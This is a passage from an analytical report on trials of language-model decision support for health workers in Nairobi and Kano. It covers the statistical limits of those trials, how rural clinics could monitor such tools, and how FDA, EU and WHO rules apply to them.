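Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's senior authors, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering". On a hopeful reading, the tool is safe and helps a little. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. At 4 cents a patient, the model would cost about $8 for each failure prevented. One would also expect a small effect in primary care, where many patients recover whatever the clinician does.

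However, the trial was too small to establish a benefit of that size. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would have required more than 30,000 patients by the standard formula. The results make a halving unlikely, but they are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

The evidence of safety is weaker than the evidence of benefit. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital, and an independent review attributed none of these events to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data can't exclude a near doubling of the odds. The paper's abstract states that the tool "was safe", but its discussion rightly warns readers not to treat the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. The trial found no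 sign of harm, which is reassuring about common problems, but ruling out rare ones would take a far larger trial.

Several features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. All of Penda's clinics had used the first version in 2024, and about half of the clinicians in Nairobi County had used the second until four days before the trial began. Some clinicians in the control group had therefore probably already learned from the tool. Clinicians in both groups shared buildings and could discuss patients, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access. Unlike in the earlier study, Penda introduced no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial.

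The trial also used GPT-4o. A newer model would probably catch more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green. The red alerts had less room for improvement because most were already appropriate, and a newer model couldn't by itself make clinicians act on them.

It is hard to predict how the results would carry over to a rural post. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more where care is worse, because Penda's audits, peer review and feedback had already reduced the errors it could correct. That is plausible for mistakes a clinician can fix on the spot, such as a wrong dose. But at Penda the tool relied on laboratory results, electronic notes, a steady connection and a stocked pharmacy, which clinics that give worse care often lack.

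The trial is even weaker evidence about illnesses that need a specialist test. Nobody checked the diagnoses against an independent reference standard, and 14 days is long enough for untreated pneumonia to become obvious but not for most missed cancers. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the analysis were over 55. If a clinician using the tool had treated the man with the cough for tuberculosis when he had lung cancer, the man could easily have answered both follow-up calls and been counted as a success.

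## What second examinations and laboratory tests showed in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, a January 2026 working paper by Jason Abaluck, Robert Pless, Nirmal Ravi, Anja Sautmann and Aaron Schwartz, reports on a study at two clinics in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. Researchers had a doctor examine the same patients to check the health workers' plans, and also ran laboratory tests for three common conditions. The clinics were private and urban, but the model's users were community health extension workers, who often run rural Nigerian posts alone.

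### Two plans for every patient

Between 30 January and 26 May 2025, 21 health workers saw 660 patients. Each visit went like this:

1. The health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and medicines. She could make a medicine conditional on a test, such as a malaria drug only if the rapid test was positive.
2. A language model commented on her notes and plan, and she revised the plan or left it alone.
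3. A doctor examined the patient independently, ordered tests and decided the treatment.
4. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms any of three tests the doctor had not ordered, for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. They ran these after the patient had gone home, so the results could not influence the doctor's plan.
5. That evening or the next day, the doctor read all the results and rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B at random, without being told which one came after the model's comments.

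The effect of the feedback is then the average, across patients, of a simple difference:

Effect = outcome for the plan after feedback − outcome for the plan before feedback

The researchers also adjusted for the order in which the doctor read the two plans. Every patient had both plans, so an uneven mix of patients could not distort the comparison, though it may have distorted the raw figures in the Kenyan trial. Because the doctor knew things about the patient that the health worker had missed, the doctor found more errors in both plans, but this shouldn't bias the difference between them.

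For the first four weeks, a software error always showed doctors the plan written before feedback ahead of the one written after it. The researchers discarded the doctors' ratings from those weeks, which left ratings for 491 visits. Their analysis of harm covers 450 of these. They kept all 660 visits for comparisons that did not depend on ratings.

The trial's registry entry, Abaluck's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025), lists the model as o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024. It is far behind today's best models, but the researchers did tell it about the clinics. They listed seven available tests, ruled out imaging, and explained that patients rarely came back, so the aim was to treat them that day. They also told it to suggest a malaria test only if nothing else explained a fever, and to give high blood pressure low priority unless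 there were signs of severe heart disease.

### Satisfied workers, unconvinced doctors

In response to the model's feedback, the health workers changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the medicines in 54%. They said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters and contained an error in only 0.5%. When they left the study, however, 10 of the 18 who answered the question said the model had made errors. Reporting an error during a visit meant writing an explanation, which may have discouraged them from reporting errors.

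The doctors who had examined the patients found many errors in the original plans and nearly as many in the revised ones.

| Doctor's judgement of the plan | Before feedback | Change after feedback, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Contains any treatment error | 64% | −0.9 |
| Lacks a diagnosis | 43% | 0.0 |
| Has a wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 19% | +0.2 |
| Lacks a medicine | 38% | −2.5 |
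| Has a wrong or unnecessary medicine | 21% | +0.4 |
| Lacks care instructions | 41% | −2.2 |
| Could cause short-term harm | 52% | −1.8 |
| Could cause long-term harm | 9% | −0.9 |

Only the decreases in missing medicines and missing instructions were statistically significant. Tests the doctors considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

The standard error implies that the true effect on treatment errors is between a 4-point reduction and a 2-point increase. In Nairobi, the physicians who reviewed notes for Korom and colleagues found about 7 points fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The Kano results make a reduction that large unlikely there, although the two studies used different models, workers and definitions of an error.

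The doctors also estimated how much healthy life each patient would lose if the clinic followed the health worker's plan instead of the doctor's. The researchers gave them a scale built from known mistakes. A child given an unnecessary antibiotic loses about 5 hours of healthy life, mostly through diarrhoea. A child whose malaria is left untreated loses 11 weeks, and a child in septic shock who isn't given the correct antibiotics loses 28 years.

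On this scale, the average loss of healthy life was about six weeks per patient before feedback and six days less after it. The estimated improvement is very imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 days gained to 23 days lost. A gain of six days per patient would be an excellent return on anything like the 4 cents that Penda paid for its model. The share of plans with very severe errors also fell by about one percentage point, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that the benefit may be concentrated in a few patients at risk of large mistakes.

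The World Bank's edition of *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* concludes that LLM decision-support tools are "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. This conclusion is fair for the average plan made with this model, but less certain for rare, serious mistakes, because 450 patients are too few to measure them.

### Malaria, urinary infection and anaemia

The laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. Patients of any age with a recent fever were eligible for malaria testing, women and girls aged seven or older for urine testing, and adults for anaemia testing. The researchers counted eligible patients without relevant symptoms as negative unless a doctor's test showed otherwise. The table gives the number of patients.

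| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Positive results | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Positive patients the worker would have tested, before feedback | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, after feedback | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Positive patients the doctor would have tested | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Negative patients the worker would have tested, before feedback | 300 | 25 | 37 |
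| The same, after feedback | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Negative patients the doctor would have tested | 129 | 11 | 16 |

Anaemia offered the most room for improvement, since the workers' original plans would have missed 45 of the 49 cases. The feedback added 27 anaemia tests, one of which was positive (3.7%). The broad screening found anaemia in about 11% of all eligible adults and 15% of those tested.

The researchers take the low yield as a sign of poor diagnostic accuracy. Three of the 27 tests have no result. If the other 24 had been given to randomly chosen eligible adults, there would have been about a 1 in 4 chance of at most one positive result, so the figures don't show that the model chose worse than chance. But it is very unlikely that the model was good at picking out anaemic patients. If 30% of the patients it selected had been anaemic, the chance of at most one positive result would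 have been about 1 in 500.

The 15 extra urine tests also found one infection, a yield slightly above the screening rate. At 50 cents a test, that is $7.50 per infection found, which could be worth paying even though most results were negative. That figure excludes the patient's time and the harm to everyone from more antibiotic use.

For malaria, by contrast, workers planned a test for more than half of the patients, although only 2.6% had the disease. The feedback removed 22 tests that would have been negative, according to the paper's tables (the figure in its text is 30), and one that would have been positive. In the last case, the model had advised the worker to make sure the rapid test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. This patient had malaria, so the drug would have been right. But most patients with a fever in those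 months did not have malaria, and the same mistake would have given them a drug they didn't need and perhaps hidden the real cause of their illness.

None of these changes clearly improved treatment. Before feedback, 7.4% of treatment decisions for the three conditions were wrong, meaning the plan either treated a patient who tested negative or failed to correctly treat one who tested positive. Feedback lowered that rate by 0.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

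These conditions are among the easiest to check in a small clinic, since none of the three tests needs a scanner or a specialist. The model was still poor at choosing whom to test for them, which is the help a rural worker most needs when deciding which patients should travel for a test.

### Which advice the workers followed

The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient, despite being instructed to be brief. To find out why so many changes had so little effect, the researchers used GPT-5 to compare each one with the doctor's independent plan and judge whether following it would have moved the health worker's plan towards the doctor's or away from it. GPT-5 then compared the worker's two plans to identify which recommendations she had followed.

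The last two columns below come from dividing the published number of recommendations followed by the number made.

| Subject of the recommendation | Towards the doctor's plan | Away from it | Followed, if towards | Followed, if away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50% | 44% | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 40% | 53% | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 57% | 25% | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 63% | 19% | 24% | 23% |
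| All | 53% | 35% | 37% | 34% |

(The remaining recommendations had no clear direction.)

Overall, workers were barely more likely to follow advice that agreed with the doctor than advice that didn't. The researchers conclude that the human in the loop is "far from a perfect safeguard", which seems right in this setting. But the workers screened some kinds of advice better than others. They rejected most of the bad advice about medicines and nearly all of the bad advice about what to tell the patient, but they followed good and bad recommendations for laboratory tests at almost the same rate. More than half of those test recommendations went against the doctor's plan.

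As in Nairobi, the workers ignored much of the good advice. They ignored about two-thirds of all recommendations, and 63% of those that agreed with the doctor. They most often ignored suggestions about history and examination, nearly two-thirds of which would have brought their notes closer to the doctor's. Some workers may have asked a suggested question without recording the answer, which GPT-5 would have counted as ignoring the advice.

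The model also missed much of what needed changing. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) presented a preliminary analysis in slides with the same title as the registry entry. They counted 3.7 differences per patient between the worker's original plan and the doctor's. The model made a relevant suggestion for fewer than 10% of these differences, and the worker followed such a suggestion for only 3% of all differences.

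### What an incomplete history explains

The model may have advised badly because the health workers' notes left out relevant symptoms. To see how much this mattered, the researchers combined the doctor's account of the patient's symptoms and examination with the health worker's diagnosis, tests and medicines. They gave the same model these combined notes and the same instructions, and asked for new feedback.

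The model's feedback improved, mainly on laboratory tests. For tests and medicines together, recommendations that moved the plan towards the doctor's rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient, and those that moved it away fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Across all topics, though, the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's.

Incomplete histories therefore explain some of the poor advice but probably not most of it. The experiment may overstate the effect of missing information. A doctor who suspects a urinary infection asks about pain on urination and writes down the answer, so her notes contain hints about her plan. Those hints make the plan easier to match, whether or not it is correct. On the other hand, the doctor's notes may also have been incomplete, so a full history could help more than these notes did.

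Recording the consultation would capture what the patient said but the worker didn't write down. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, set out a study in two Rwandan districts that uses audio recordings of community health workers with their patients. A recording would still lack answers to questions the worker didn't ask. The model would have to suggest asking them, and in Kano the workers acted on only about a quarter of such suggestions.

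### Why the reviewers of the notes disagreed

Three academic doctors in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, reviewed the plans of 59 patients they had never met. For each patient, two of them independently judged the plans without knowing which came after feedback. Their assessments were much more favourable than those of the doctors who had examined the patients.

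| For the same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | Examining doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error before feedback | 63% | 93% |
| Change after feedback, in points | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans with a risk of long-term harm before feedback | 20% | 47% |
| Change after feedback, in points | −8.4 | −6.5 |

The academics preferred the plan written after feedback far more often than the original. The examining doctors slightly preferred the original, but that difference could be due to chance.

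Note review judges care from the written record alone, so it probably overrates tools that make the record fuller, as Penda's did in Nairobi. There, Agweyu and colleagues found that reviewers gave better ratings with the tool, but treatment failure did not fall significantly. Reviewers elsewhere also tend to like assisted text. The preprint *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) compared Nigerian health workers' replies to patients with and without help from ChatGPT-3.5. It reports that even reviewers without clinical training preferred the assisted replies and found them more trustworthy.

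The evidence against note review is limited, however. Kano's academic reviewers read the examining doctor's notes and all the test results as well as the health worker's record. The two groups reported similar improvements in long-term harm, although the examining doctors' figure could be due to chance. The sample was also small, with 59 patients chosen because the examining doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or seen a large difference between the two plans. It shows that reviewers can disagree sharply about difficult cases, but not how far note review would mislead across all patients.

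The abstract of an earlier preprint of *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* concluded that the results highlighted "a gap between chart-based reviews and real-world clinical relevance". The January 2026 abstract has no such sentence, and the paper now raises the possibility that the academics were right.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about high blood pressure. In an example from the paper, a woman had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the health worker planned to give her naproxen. The model recommended measuring her blood pressure again, treating it if it stayed high, and considering whether to give naproxen, which can raise it further. The advice was sensible and needed only a blood pressure cuff, and the model gave it even though its instructions made blood pressure a low priority.

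High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms but increases the risk of a stroke years later. The academics, with their longer training, may have weighed that risk properly. The examining doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came about a sore leg would take tablets for years, especially where few patients return. The study did not follow the patients to find out which group was right. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often clinicians diagnosed or started treating high blood pressure, so any such benefit was not evident in the care those patients received.

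### How reliable were the examining doctors?

The doctors were an imperfect reference standard. By the researchers' counts, the doctors would have tested only 9 of the 15 patients with malaria, fewer than the health workers would have. They would also have missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia. A recommendation to test one of those 45 would have been correct but counted as moving away from the doctor's plan. This makes the analysis of recommendations least reliable for laboratory tests, where the model seemed to do worst. But the test results also showed little gain, so the doctors' missed cases can't explain the whole finding.

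Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) anticipated this problem in the analysis plan they filed before the study, where they wrote that the doctors had the best information about the patient but might also make mistakes. They therefore had the academics check the doctors' own notes for serious errors, and the academics reported such errors in only two encounters. This is only partly reassuring because the academics judged the doctors by reviewing notes, the method whose reliability is in question.

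The doctors rating the plans correctly guessed which one followed the feedback 58% of the time, somewhat better than chance, so their suspicions could have affected their ratings. Any bias was probably in the model's favour, because they tended to give higher ratings to the plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

World Bank staff reran the calculations and reproduced the published results, according to *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025). However, outside researchers can't freely download the data.

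### What would differ in a rural post

The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. Feedback to drop a malaria test does little harm when about 3% of patients have the disease, but the same feedback could lead clinics to miss many cases in the rainy season, when malaria causes a large share of fevers. A clinic that copied the researchers' instructions would need to change the advice on malaria testing with the seasons.

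The workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, which may have made them less careful than usual. Or they may have been more careful because researchers were watching. They faced no pressure from patients who wanted antibiotics and no temptation to sell more medicines. The researchers think this made overtreatment look rarer than it is in ordinary care, which would have left the model fewer mistakes to correct.

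Sautmann and colleagues add that EHA Clinics, which runs both clinics, has better-trained health workers than average. Workers at a typical rural post might make more of the simple mistakes that a model can correct. They would probably also record less of the patient's history, and they would have no doctor on site. A better model should give better advice than o1-mini did, but its advice would still depend on what the worker asked and wrote down.

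The patients also differed from those at a rural clinic. The study left out emergencies, injuries and check-ups, according to the trial record reproduced by Syfrah. Health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a doctor, so most of the plans were for people they would not usually have treated alone. At a remote post, the most important decision about such a patient may be whether to refer them. The analysis plan included checking whether feedback improved that decision, but the working paper reports no result.

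## Showing that a tool is safe where diagnoses are rarely confirmed

In Kano, researchers could check the health workers' plans because they brought doctors and extra laboratory tests into the clinics. An ordinary rural post has neither. If it can't do the tests that would diagnose lung cancer, it has no reference standard to show that a model was wrong to suggest tuberculosis, so nobody may ever record the error.

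### What a clean record is worth

Let *h* be the share of patients whom a tool's advice seriously harms, and *d* the share of those harms that the clinic finds out about. The chance of recording no harm at all in *n* patients is about *e*^(−*nhd*). This falls to 5% when *nhd* = 3, so a clinic with a clean record after *n* patients can be 95% confident only that:

*h* < 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

Suppose a clinic has used a tool for 3,000 patients without recording any harm. If it finds out about every harm, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it finds out about only one harm in ten, the true rate is probably below 1 in 100. If the clinic never finds out about harms, the record is no evidence that the tool is safe, however many patients it covers.

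The value of *d* depends on the illness. A clinic will probably hear about a child who has a severe reaction to a drug, but not about a cancer that kills someone at home a year later. Monitoring mostly means raising *d*, and each method raises it for different kinds of error.

### Before anyone acts on the advice

Local vignettes are written cases that clinicians base on the patients they see. Each has an agreed answer, which real cases in the clinic lack, and testing a model on them puts nobody at risk. PATH describes sessions in which the University of Birmingham helped teams from six countries test their tools on such vignettes. Most tools handled the core medicine well, but teams working on maternal health and antibiotic use found that models sometimes missed local danger signs.

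Vignettes can also reveal unrealistic advice. Intelehealth, which provides telemedicine in rural and tribal India, had 20 clinicians work through cases with and without a model. According to PATH, diagnostic accuracy improved by 12% with the model, but clinicians recommended tests and referrals better without it. Some of the model's suggestions were more suited to an ideal health system than to rural India.

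The weakness of a vignette is that its writer chooses what information the model receives. Most writers would include a stiff neck in a meningitis case, even though a hurried health worker might not have checked for one. A developer could reduce this problem by testing the model on past cases in which a hospital later confirmed the diagnosis, and giving it only what the first clinic wrote down. This test would still exclude patients who never reached a hospital.

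The next step is to run the tool silently, recording its advice on real patients without showing it to staff. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this shadow deployment, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A silent run shows how often the tool recommends a scan the clinic can't do, how well it handles sparse notes, and how often its advice differs from the health worker's decision. It doesn't show which is right, or what the health worker would have done with the advice.

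A silent run also needs a rule for emergencies. In Nairobi, the hidden software produced red alerts that nobody could see about a young adult, who then died. Someone should read the most serious alerts as they appear, even if intervening makes the test results harder to interpret.

### Once patients depend on it

Experts who audit a sample of notes can find advice that contradicts a guideline, does not account for a recorded result or includes a made-up finding, but they can't see what nobody wrote down. Their standards also vary, as the conflicting reviews of the first version of Penda's tool showed, so reviewers should agree on what counts as harmful before they start.

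Getting the notes to a reviewer may also be difficult. PATH reports a survey of more than 800 clinicians in 90 countries, in which fewer than a fifth used electronic records and nearly half relied on paper. At many rural posts, someone would have to photograph the notes and send them.

Follow-up calls reach patients who never come back. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues had research assistants ring every day until someone answered, and they lost touch with only 90 of 9,702 patients. The trial enrolled only people willing and able to take calls, which would exclude many people in areas with poor phone coverage. Calls after two weeks, as in that trial, miss most cancers. A patient whose viral fever went away by itself after unnecessary malaria drugs would also count as a success. Another call after six months would show whether the man with the cough was still losing weight or had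 died, but not what was wrong with him.

Incident reports cost little and can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, such as alerts that don't appear on the screen. But they depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the tool. A fall in reports may mean that care has become safer or that staff have stopped reporting incidents.

A referral hospital has the tests that the clinic lacks, so its feedback can show that a tool's suggestion was wrong, but only for patients who reach the hospital. Suppose a district has 1,000 patients with a long cough and weight loss, 150 of whom have lung cancer, and a tool advises health workers which of the 1,000 to refer for a scan.

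| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advises referral | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Tool does not | 90 | 810 | 900 |

If everyone follows the tool's advice, the hospital finds cancer in 60 of the 100 patients it receives, which looks excellent. The tool has missed 90 of the 150 cancers, but the hospital's figures would be the same if those 90 patients had not had cancer.

### Testing a random sample

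The district could estimate how many cancers the tool missed by testing some of the patients it did not refer. If the district chose 90 of the 900 at random and paid for their journeys and scans, it would expect to find about nine cancers. Nine cancers in the sample would suggest about 90 among all 900, though because of chance the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 160. Even this imprecise estimate would be enough to show that the tool was missing many cancers.

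Patients have to be chosen at random, because the estimate will be too high if health workers send those who look most ill. Some of those chosen will refuse to travel, and they may differ from those who agree. This is less of a problem for tuberculosis because a courier can take the sputum instead.

Random testing is the only one of these methods that gives the clinic a reference standard for patients nobody suspected of having the disease. It also gives those patients a test they would not otherwise have had. The Kano researchers did something similar for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. Neither they nor the Kenyan investigators tested this way for a disease that needs a scan or a biopsy to confirm.

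### How many patients a rare harm takes

Deaths and hospital admissions are easier to count because counting them doesn't require a correct diagnosis. But they are rare, so only a very large comparison can show whether a tool makes them more common.

In the Kenyan trial, about 4 in 1,000 patients treated without the tool died or went into hospital within two weeks. Suppose a tool raised that to 5 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there was none, researchers would need this many patients in each group:

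*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.005 − 0.004)² ≈ 70,000

That makes 140,000 patients in total. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their trial's planned sample size by 1.5, which here would give about 210,000 patients.

The estimate of more than 100,000 patients, given earlier, is of the same order of magnitude. After the trial's safety board first met, PATH hired two academics to work out how much larger the trial would have to be to study serious events as a main outcome, and their simulations produced that estimate. The investigators decided not to extend the trial.

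A post that sees 30 patients a day, 300 days a year, would take almost 16 years to treat 140,000 people, but a thousand such posts would take five days. The Horizon 1000 programme could therefore gather this evidence during its rollout if it randomly chose which clinics got the tool first and recorded deaths and admissions in all of them. Randomising whole clinics would require many more patients, but even ten times as many would take less than two months to enrol. Counting deaths and admissions for only two weeks would still miss the cancers.

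### When the model, the prompt or the connection changes

Evidence about a tool applies to the version tested. Agweyu and colleagues used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and describe their results as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. In a small network, a trial of 140,000 patients could easily still be running when a newer model replaces the one being tested.

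A newer model will usually be better on average, but it may make new mistakes. Rewording the prompt can also cause new mistakes, as can a change at the clinic, such as a broken X-ray machine, a less experienced health worker taking over, or malaria returning in the rainy season.

Many tools run on another company's model, so the seller may not control updates to that model. FDA has asked manufacturers how they could detect and respond to such updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA also wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished product, so good results for the underlying model would not be enough.

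Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has proposed running the same test cases every night and comparing the replies. This is useful for clinics without a reference standard, because they can detect a changed reply without knowing the correct diagnosis. If an update alters 12 of 300 replies, a doctor can review those 12 in an evening. The comparison can't detect changes in kinds of cases that the test set leaves out.

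A lost connection does the least harm when staff notice it straight away. If a tool displays only warnings, its screen looks the same whether the treatment plan is sound or the network is down. Penda's green tick avoids this problem because staff can tell from a missing tick that the plan wasn't checked. A reply may also arrive after the patient has left, so someone has to be responsible for reading it and calling the patient back. Some tools could switch to a smaller model stored on the phone, but that model would need its own tests.

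Health workers in Nigeria have tried a hotline that needs no internet connection at their end. They dial a toll-free number from a basic phone and hear guidance generated by GPT-4. PATH reports that they could use it effectively only after structured training and with continuous supervision. Any health post that uses such a tool still needs paper guidelines and a health worker who remembers how to use them.

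### A minimum safety argument for one clinic

A safety argument is an account of what a clinic will use a tool for, why that use is safe enough, and what would make the clinic stop. For example, an imaginary health post has one community health extension worker, rapid tests for malaria and HIV, and a glucose meter, and the nearest X-ray machine is 60 kilometres away. Its safety argument could be as short as this.

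| Part | What the post commits to |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The worker uses the tool to check doses and guidelines, and to list danger signs and possible diagnoses. She never uses it to rule out a disease. |
| Available tests | The prompt lists the three tests and gives the distance to the X-ray. The worker updates it when kits run out. |
| Escalation | If a patient has a danger sign, the worker rings the hospital and arranges transport, whatever the tool advises. She marks untested diagnoses as unconfirmed and sets a return date. |
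| Monitoring | A district doctor reviews 50 randomly chosen replies a month. A nurse phones patients after two weeks and six months. Once a year, the hospital tests a random sample of patients. |
| Stopping | The worker stops using the tool if the doctor finds eight or more potentially harmful replies in a month, if it advises against referring a patient with a danger sign, if the model or prompt changes without a retest, or if the reviews lapse. |

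The limit of eight is a compromise between stopping the tool by chance and missing a real rise in harmful replies. If 8% of replies are potentially harmful, as in Penda's first version, chance alone will stop the tool about once every two years. If the rate rises to 20%, the doctor will find eight or more in about four months out of five. A better model should start with a lower rate, and the post could then set a stricter limit. The doctor will still find only errors that show in the notes, so the plan also includes calls and random testing.

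These reviews may be hard to fund. At the $9.17 per question that raters received in the Rwandan study, 50 reviews a month would cost about $460, so neighbouring posts would probably have to share a reviewer and a smaller sample.

Clinics could also share a safety board. The Kenyan trial's board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Investigators had to report every serious event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it. A clinic that buys a tool has no such oversight unless someone sets it up.

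### When decision support counts as a medical device

Regulators mostly ask developers for evidence, and only if the software counts as a medical device. They are unlikely to ask a single rural health post for a safety argument.

In the United States, much decision support doesn't. FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

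1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions and does not direct them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that names a single diagnosis would normally fail the third condition. FDA now says it won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls this a softening of FDA's 2022 position. One of FDA's examples is a tool that names one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A tool that named only tuberculosis for the man with the cough would not qualify, since he has a 60% chance of having something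 else. A tool that listed several possibilities probably would.

The FDA does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions, because the clinician has too little time to review the advice. A tool that advises a health worker to refer a convulsing child immediately would therefore probably count as a device, while one that lists causes of a six-week cough would not. For a clinic without tests, this is almost backwards, because the health worker can see the convulsions but can't check what is causing the cough.

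In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers devices using language models. Under the proposed approach, risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Developers would then test the finished product on set cases, confirm its performance in increasingly realistic settings and monitor it after launch. FDA states on its page for the paper that the document is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years.

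The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that a developer intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally a medical device, and most of it needs approval from an outside body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI devices also fall under the high-risk rules of the AI Act. These rules add duties such as documenting training data and arranging human oversight.

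An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed those duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Medical devices must already comply with device law. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a pending reform of device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in keeping the rules.

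The World Health Organization issued non-binding guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other data. It advises governments to have an agency assess and approve these models for health care, as far as resources allow, and to require independent audits after release when the models are widely used.

South Africa comes closest to that advice among the poorer countries considered here. According to PATH, the South African regulator issued its first guidance on AI medical devices in 2025. Under the guidance, developers must show that their devices are safe and beneficial in local populations and monitor them for unsafe output after launch. The regulator also singled out generative AI as difficult because its output is unpredictable and its intended use is broad. Evidence from a well-equipped hospital in Johannesburg might count as local but still reveal little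 about how a tool would perform in a rural clinic.

In Kenya, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that Penda's tool was outside its remit. Agweyu and colleagues don't give the board's reasons. An ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission approved the trial instead, but this did not certify the tool for routine care.

The tool a health worker is most likely to use is a general chatbot on her own phone. It probably falls outside medical device rules almost everywhere, because those rules usually depend on what the developer says the product is for.

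### If the clinician cannot check

FDA's fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for advice will use their own judgement. FDA also recommends that the software point out missing information and that its intended users be able to understand the reasoning. In one of FDA's examples, the users also have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the advice. A tool that showed an extension worker the message "no chest X-ray, so lung cancer remains possible" would follow these recommendations well.

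But a health worker can review the basis for a diagnosis without being able to tell whether it is right. The health worker can confirm that the man has lost weight and is coughing up blood, and agree that both suggest tuberculosis, but still have no way to discover that he has cancer. The assumption is reasonable for a drug dose that the health worker can look up in a table, but not for a diagnosis that only an unavailable test could correct.

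Under an FDA discussion paper, software for patients may count as riskier because patients often lack the expertise to recognise errors (*FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The same reasoning applies to a health worker without tests. A better rule would require the developer to arrange outside checks whenever the intended user, in the intended clinic, could not discover that the advice was wrong.

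### Do strict rules deny care to those with least?

Business groups and advocates of early deployment both warn that badly designed rules will keep useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) applies this warning to rules that are too strict or too loose, and lists better access in underserved communities among the benefits at stake. The Chamber's members include companies that make these products. Gates makes a stronger version of the same argument, saying that poor countries shouldn't have to wait.

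Defenders of strict rules can reply that patients still get their existing care when a tool is withheld. They lose something only if the tool works, which the developer has to show. In Nairobi and Kano, the benefit to patients was uncertain and probably small on average. If regulators accept weaker evidence for poor clinics, the people least able to get a second opinion will bear the risk, and developers will have less reason to do better studies.

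Advocates of faster access can reply that nobody demands such proof of existing care. If regulators required a trial of 140,000 patients, no small developer could meet the standard, and the model would be out of date by the time the trial ended. Health workers would meanwhile keep asking general chatbots, so a strict rule could leave them using an unmonitored tool instead of a monitored one.

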